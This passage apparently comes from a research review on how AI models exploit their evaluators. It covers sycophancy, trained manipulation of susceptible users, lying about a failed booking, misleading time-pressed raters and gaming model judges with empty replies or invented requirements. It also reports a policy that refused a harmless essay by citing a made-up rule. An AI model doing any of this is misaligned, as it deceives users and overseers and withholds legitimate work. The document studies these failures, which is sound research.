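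The crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions, so the answers did not flatter them. Their mistakes show that a well-written case for a falsehood can persuade people who can't check it, which fits the gap view. The preference model's mistakes are harder to explain that way, because it selected more truthful answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversation. It could already distinguish some of the falsehoods from the corrections, much like the pathologists who had the right answer before accepting the AI's wrong one.

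Later work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's dataset, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects ratings in five countries. Often the user's claim was valid, so agreement was appropriate. When the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The results seem to depend a great deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge, as the local-weakness view predicts. Selection can amplify even a weak preference, but Bhattacharjee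 and colleagues did not train models on these ratings to test whether it would.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing exploitation without a capability gap between the model and its evaluators. The study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In three of four settings, the same model simulated the users who rated it. In the fourth, GPT-4o-mini simulated them because Llama did not do so realistically enough.

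In each round, the policy talked to the users and then trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It could find new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and much of what earned approval ran against its safety training. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- In conversations resembling therapy, the policy encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
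- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Most users had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they gave sensible feedback. A minority seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. Any detail that distinguished the two groups was enough, even if the users' backgrounds did not say who was gullible.

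A developer who looked at averages would have missed this behaviour, because with 2% of users susceptible, the trained policy scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking.

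The policy had no advantage in general ability over its simulated users. But the researchers had instructed the model playing those users to reward bad advice, even though it could have judged the advice well. The experiment shows that a small model can find such a weakness and learn which users have it, but not how many real people do. It also doesn't settle whether the policy understood what it was doing. When the researchers let it reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

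### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change on its own.

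OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had reacted well.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had praised destructive ideas and supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in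 GPT‑4o*. In a passage of that statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

GPT-4o could answer questions on many subjects that most of its users could not, so its flattery is not a clear example of an AI system exploiting evaluators without being more capable than them. But recognising flattery takes no special knowledge, and many users recognised it. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, while the harm was easier to see over many conversations. The expert testers spent longer with the model, and their assessment was more accurate than the aggregate user ratings, but OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings.

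### What flattery does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) measured how much people like flattery and how it affects them. The researchers first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a related study by Cheng and several of the same colleagues, found an average of 42% across eight models, ranging from 18% to 65%.

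In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI's response to it, and imagined being the person asking for advice. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the AI either to endorse what people had done or to avoid endorsing it.

| Difference made by the sycophantic AI (scales from 1 to 7) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
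|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. These effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not limited to especially credulous people.

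In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people discussed their own conflicts with an AI that had only their side of the story. They knew far more about the conflicts than the AI did, but they still gave higher ratings to the flattering version, which left them less willing to make amends. A system trained on such ratings could therefore exploit this preference without knowing more about the conflict than the rater. But the researchers set up the flattery themselves instead of letting it emerge from training, and they measured what people intended to do straight afterwards, not what they did.

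### Imitation as a rival explanation

Before anyone rates its answers, a language model learns to predict text by people who agree with one another, soften criticism and defer to professors. Developers usually then train it to imitate example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. A model could learn to flatter at either stage without anyone rewarding it for flattery.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy sided with the user on Perez and colleagues' opinion questions. Random answers would do so about 50% of the time.

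| Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The researchers also tested how the models give advice and how they respond when a user disputes their answer. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After fine-tuning, OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions came at a later stage that rewards answers a computer can verify, so it is hard to attribute to raters who prefer agreement.

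These results are strong evidence that sycophancy can arise without human approval, but weaker evidence about what approval does, because preference training in these models need not involve human preferences. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that most of OLMo 3's preference data paired an answer from a large model, marked as preferred, with one from a much smaller model, marked as rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a GPT model chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3.

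That paper also found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at this stage, a much bigger change than Yang and colleagues found in their tests. Yet when *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* used a model judge to search the data for sycophantic replies, the judge flagged less than 1% of the pairs, and more of the flagged replies were among the rejected answers. The trained model's sycophancy depended instead on the difference in sycophancy between the models that wrote the preferred answers and those that wrote the rejected ones. Flattery can therefore pass from one model to another through answers that contain no visible flattery. If the model that wrote the preferred answers had learned to flatter from human ratings, the new model would pick up that flattery by imitation, and comparing stages of its training would not reveal that the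 flattery came from those ratings.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. They measured how strongly each model preferred its own answer, in log-odds, and how much that preference fell when someone suggested another answer. If a suggestion lowers the preference by 1.5, a model that started at 2 keeps its answer, while one that started at 1 switches. A trained model may therefore change its answers less often only because it is more confident, even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight.

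Every pretrained model deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor than to an unreliable source. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which a suggested answer began to influence models within the first few billion words or word fragments of pretraining. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, while every model with later training changed its answer more often than its pretrained version. Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with pretrained models abandoning correct answers more often than the finished models. Their simulated users supported objections with arguments and citations, so the test partly measured how easily a model is persuaded.

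To separate approval from imitation, researchers need to start from one model and change only what earns approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B and a model judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy of the model on a scoring guide that emphasised it and another on a guide that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copy trained to show the value gave inappropriate agreement more often in all 20 pairs. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, and the difference had grown throughout training. Imitation of earlier text can't explain the difference, because both copies started from the same model. However, the effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

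Williams and colleagues' experiment is also hard to explain by imitation alone, since their policy began with mostly harmless replies and learned to single out the users who would reward harmful ones. A similar test with human raters is missing. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do, because people are more likely to believe a mistake in a question they asked themselves. Training two copies of one model, one on each kind of rating, would test this, but Shapira and colleagues did not run that experiment.

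Imitation can also supply the flattering answers that selection for approval then reinforces. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and pointed out that training would have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly discouraged it. The preference model therefore contributed to the sycophancy persisting, even if it did not create it.

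### Whether more capable models flatter more

Shapira and colleagues say that sycophancy tends to increase with a model's size, but they rely on older studies. One of these, a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues, found that larger PaLM models from Google were more sycophantic. Yao and colleagues report that the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's pretrained models the same year and found little or no sycophancy. A user's wrong suggestion affected GPT-4 the least of the five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested.

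Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement that the user's claim did not deserve. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average across models was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

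A highly capable model can therefore flatter very little, which counts against the idea that sycophancy must increase as models improve. But the 14 models came from different companies with different training methods, so the comparison can't show that ability itself reduces flattery. To test this, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model on the same ratings. Williams and colleagues tried Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased there too. However, they had adjusted the training less carefully than for Llama, so the results do not show which size was worse.

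## Human raters swayed by length, confidence and time pressure

Paid raters who judge answers to other people's questions have less reason than users to want answers that agree with them. But a long or confident-sounding answer can still win their approval without being better, and so can one whose errors they don't have time to find.

### Systematic and random error

Suppose a rater's score for an answer is q + b + e, where q is the answer's true quality, b is a bias all the raters share, such as a liking for long answers, and e is a random error that averages zero. Averaging the scores of n independent raters divides the variance of e by n but leaves b unchanged.

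When raters decide by majority vote, adding more of them can increase the effect of a bias they share. If each rater has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of nine raters accepts it 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time. If a confident tone raises each rater's chance to 60%, the figures rise to 73% for nine raters and 98% for 101.

A reward model averages over raters, because developers fit a single set of scores to thousands of choices. Random disagreements largely cancel out, but a shared preference becomes part of the score. Hiring more raters reduces this bias only if the new raters don't share it. Otherwise the overseer has to change how raters work, or measure the bias and subtract it from the scores.

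### Length and tone in early feedback training

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced much of the apparent benefit of feedback training to longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences, then sorted the answers into narrow bands of length. Within each band, they compared rewards before and after training, so any gain had to come from something other than length. They also trained models with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length.

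| Source of preferences | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after standard training | Win rate after length-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, general questions | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes, technical questions | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| Synthetic preferences, dialogue | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

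The win rates measure how often language models standing in for human raters preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. These simulated raters may also have favoured length. But length-only training did more than lengthen answers. On the general questions, it beat picking the longest of eight answers from the original model, even though its answers were shorter on average. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetitive padding and led the trained model to write more descriptively.

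All three sets of preferences favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length, with a correlation of 0.72 for the general questions. When the researchers balanced the preferences for those questions by length, the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little from the raters besides a preference for length. A policy needs hardly any ability to exploit such a bias, since it only has to write more.

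A confident tone can also stop raters from noticing errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer authoritatively, cautiously or in their usual style. Crowd-workers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers.

| Style of answer | Answers crowd-workers marked as containing factual errors | Answers the researchers marked as containing factual errors |
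|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but the crowd-workers found the fewest in them. Hosking and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on each answer, but pooling could not remove a bias they shared, and the majority may have outvoted the few who spotted an error. The instructions told the crowd-workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could probably have found many of the errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

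The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own checks, which they acknowledge were not strictly unbiased. They also found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than another company's models at the same rated quality. They suggest feedback training may have caused this, but the models differed in other ways.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023, ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the one they prefer. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models.

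A leaderboard can correct for style by adding a term to that formula. The chance that a voter prefers answer A to answer B becomes σ(s_A − s_B + γd), where s is a model's score, d is the difference in style between the answers, such as length or number of headings, and γ is the average effect of that difference on votes. The scores then compare the models as if they wrote in the same style. Chatbot Arena has offered such a correction since 2024. But the method corrects only for features that someone has measured, and it may penalise a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

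Companies can also gain from random error in the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let a few companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference could easily be chance, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The simulation results are hard to rely on because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten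 versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

More votes would shrink this advantage, because it comes from random error, but would not remove an advantage gained by suiting voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The votes alone cannot show whether publishing the higher-scoring version would mean choosing the better model or rewarding a style that voters like.

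In another experiment, researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Some of the gain may be genuine, since the model was trained on the kinds of requests users make.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's organisers disputed their analysis. The audit ends in April 2025. Even if all its findings are right, people at the companies chose which versions to submit and publish, so private testing is poor evidence about what a model of limited ability can do to its evaluators.

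### Raters with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

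The researchers used substitutes for human ratings during training. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in a similar way, by writing two or three simple tests.

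New raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 raters on the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes per question. The programming task used ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate before and after | False-positive rate before and after |
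|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy, but the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming, the paper's headline figures. Wen and colleagues calculated these increases only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the raters were not simply facing harder problems. The raters did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

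When the original reading model was wrong, it often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, whereas the trained model invented more convincing evidence and gave consistent arguments for its wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Raters struggled to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which many of the faulty programs passed.

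For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding only correct answers, or programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. They concluded that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because those rewards were flawed.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and reported several faults, including two in the reading task that they consider major bugs:

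- The training software cut the stories so short that the model had enough text to answer only about one question in eight, according to a check with GPT-4o.
- The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no story. They could reward a plausible argument but had almost no way to tell whether it was true.
- In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

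Chandna and colleagues noticed the problem when they reproduced the reading experiment and found that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work without all the facts. Chandna and colleagues responded that the original paper never mentioned these limits and had presented its training as standard practice.

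They then reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They found no reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls.

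In a further check, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but again left out the text that had been missing, and accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. Omitting the text was therefore not enough to reproduce the original pattern, although they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the omission. Their definition of reward hacking also excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, which still count as evaluator exploitation.

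Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two experiments, partly because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They dispute how much Wen and colleagues' results show about ordinary training on paid raters' judgments, but not the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback and consider it a plausible risk for future models.

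This criticism does not undermine the measurements of the raters. Whatever caused the models to change, people with limited time accepted more of their wrong answers afterwards. In the reading task, the raters had the whole passage, while the model had trained on only a fraction of each one and answered little better than chance. The model therefore misled people who had more information than it did, with no apparent advantage at answering the questions. However, the raters could not make full use of the passage, because reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes would require reading more than 1,200 words a minute. This supports the view that local weakness matters more than overall ability.

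The evidence that ordinary feedback training has this effect is much weaker than it first appeared. Without the story, the model could not reliably earn approval by being right, so making its arguments more convincing was one of the few ways left to raise its reward. In the rerun, it could earn approval by answering correctly, and its accuracy improved. The programming result is less affected because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but nobody has yet shown that it would hold in a corrected experiment.

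### Small models that persuade

A small model might also persuade people with help from another model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation with an AI. The persuasive effect is the difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

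The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o used on its own.

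However, the small model relied on a much larger model to choose its replies. The result shows that selection can make up for a lack of general ability in the model that writes the replies, but not that a small system can match a large one without a capable judge. Training the small model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, without the reward model, did not make it significantly more persuasive.

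Greater scale also made models more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power among models with the same training after the initial stage. But two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be similar in scale differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later training. General ability therefore matters for persuasion, but it can matter less than what developers select for.

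Whether this is exploitation depends on why people changed their minds. The issues had no agreed right answer, and someone who changes her opinion after hearing good evidence has not made a mistake. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims tended to be false. Choosing replies with the reward model reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But when the researchers told a larger Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods may therefore have been a by-product of making so many claims.

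The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, too little time to check many claims. Participants may have treated the quantity of evidence as a sign of its quality, much as raters treated length and confidence as signs of a good answer, though the experiments did not test this directly. The experiments also did not compare the models with human persuaders, so they do not show that the models were more persuasive than people. The small model's result is best described as a narrow skill gained through selection by a larger model. It is weaker evidence that a model can exploit evaluators without being more capable than them than the reading experiment, where researchers knew which answers were wrong.

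## Weaker models trained against equal or stronger model judges

Model judges allow a direct test of whether a policy can exploit an evaluator at least as capable as itself, because researchers can measure a model judge's ability more exactly than a human rater's. They can test how accurately the judge solves the policy's problems. They can also show it the same wrong answer under different instructions, without fatigue or memory of its last verdict affecting the result.

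### A judge that had the right answer in front of it

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that went wrong, in which the policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, about ten times as large. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's reply, and only had to decide whether the reply matched the reference.

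During training, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers then gave it 5,000 new questions, 94% of its replies contained only the words "Thought Process:". Most of the others were similar openings, such as a line about solving the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these empty replies as correct.

The researchers then tried ten empty replies, including a colon and a blank space, on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted one of these replies on 53.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten replies an average of 66.8% of the time across five sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that very large judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the reply. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's instructions, its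 false-positive rate on the school mathematics problems fell from 87.6% to zero. But on a set of general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

To repair the weakness, the researchers kept only the first sentence of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on both accepted the ten empty replies only 0.1% of the time, and it agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted the empty replies 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a judge with no such training. But the researchers tested the repaired judges on a fixed list of replies, not against a policy that could search for new ones.

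### An 8-billion-parameter model that fooled much larger judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied requests that have no single right answer. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate those scores, then trained policies against those judges.

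Some of these judges gave a score without reasoning first. The largest had 14 billion parameters, and the smallest policy had 4 billion. Every policy eventually exploited its judge, earning high scores from it while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Wang has since compared judges of different sizes more directly. If gpt-oss-120b's scores are a fair measure of quality, a policy exploited a judge more than three times its size.

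Other judges reasoned before scoring. Liu and colleagues trained them to imitate both gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and its scores, a method called *distillation*. These judges seemed to work, because the policies trained against them also earned higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

But the researchers found that the most successful policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. In one example, a user wanted an essay on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing a made-up platform rule against such writing, then added what looked like a separate assessment praising the refusal. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted the made-up rule and gave the refusal the top score. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. The judge's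 instructions already warned about outputs designed to win high scores, and rewriting the instructions to target this trick did not help.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, did better. The table shows win rates corrected for style.

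| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that compared pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a judge that scored single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The last row shows a related model with almost nine times as many parameters as the original Llama model and no training against these judges. It won only 8.2% of comparisons on hard prompts, so the 8-billion-parameter policies were almost certainly far less capable than GPT-4.1 at the tasks themselves.

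The second policy instead added made-up requirements to the user's request. For example, when a user asked for a program that takes screenshots from a video, the policy wrote one, then restated the request with added requirements such as exact headings and a particular last word. Its answer met these requirements, and GPT-4.1 marked the opponent down for ignoring them. Some of this policy's wins may have been deserved, because it did attempt the task. The paper reports no human ratings of either policy, though refusing to write a harmless essay is plainly a failure.

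### Whether the large judges were the ones being exploited

Neither policy trained directly against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1. The training judges had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, no more than the policies. Someone who thinks the capability gap matters could argue that the policies learned to exploit judges of their own size or smaller, and that the tricks happened to work on larger ones too.

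Distillation explains part of this. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on gpt-oss-120b's scores but not its reasoning. This judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely as the distilled one did (85.1 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies trained against it learned to fool it, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. To fool gpt-oss-120b, a policy apparently had to train against a judge that reasoned like it, much as the Go adversary trained against copies of KataGo. Publishing a judge's reasoning may therefore help others find its weaknesses.

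This can't fully explain the results with GPT-4.1, because the researchers did not distil its reasoning. However, OpenAI made both large judges, so they may share some weaknesses.

The policy also needed a long search, with training taking up to 1,200 steps, or about five days on 64 high-end processors, including those that ran the judge. Two other policies, trained from Qwen models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, did worse, which the researchers attributed to differences between the original models. So a policy can exploit a judge without matching its general ability, but some weak models find an effective trick more easily than others.

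### One model as both policy and judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) avoids the question of transfer because it used the same model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, then judged them without seeing the right answer. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely, and the whole cycle ran twice. A gold label recorded which answers were right.

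On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Greater leniency in the judge does not fully explain the rise, because in a smaller test on 128 problems, an unchanged copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge did not become more likely to overrate the policy.

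The policy and judge had the same parameters, but the judge was much more accurate at the task. Zhou made the policy answer in a short format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked them itself. Training the policy against this stronger judge still raised approval without improving quality.

The policy may have been less weak than it seemed. It was the same network as the judge, so it may have been good at predicting what the judge would accept, even though the answer format stopped it from working out the right answers. But Zhou also trained a Qwen policy against a judge from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, and the judge's acceptance rate still ended up 40 percentage points above the policy's accuracy. Exploitation therefore doesn't require shared parameters, though they may make it worse.

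The effect was less consistent in other models. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether the policy learns to exploit the weakness depends partly on chance. With Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, the effect was smaller, probably because this judge was strict and initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers. Zhou's paper, like Liu and colleagues', is a recent preprint.

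### How far approval can exceed accuracy

The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows from three numbers. Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *FP* the judge's false-positive rate and *FN* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − *FN* of the right answers and a share *FP* of the wrong ones, so:

- Acceptance = *a*(1 − *FN*) + (1 − *a*)*FP*
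- Acceptance − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*FP* − *a* × *FN*

Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Right answers contribute 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 to the acceptance rate, and wrong answers contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The judge therefore accepts 91% of answers when only 20% are right, a difference of 0.71. The second formula also gives 0.72 − 0.01 = 0.71.

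The difference can never exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that is right 90% of the time can therefore gain at most ten percentage points of undeserved approval, however bad the judge is. Zhou calls this limit falsifiable, but it has to hold whenever both rates come from the same answers, since a judge cannot accept more than 100% of them. The limit could fail only if it used the policy's accuracy before training and training then made the policy worse. The more informative finding is that training brought the difference close to the limit when accuracy was low:

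| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible difference | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, varied school mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

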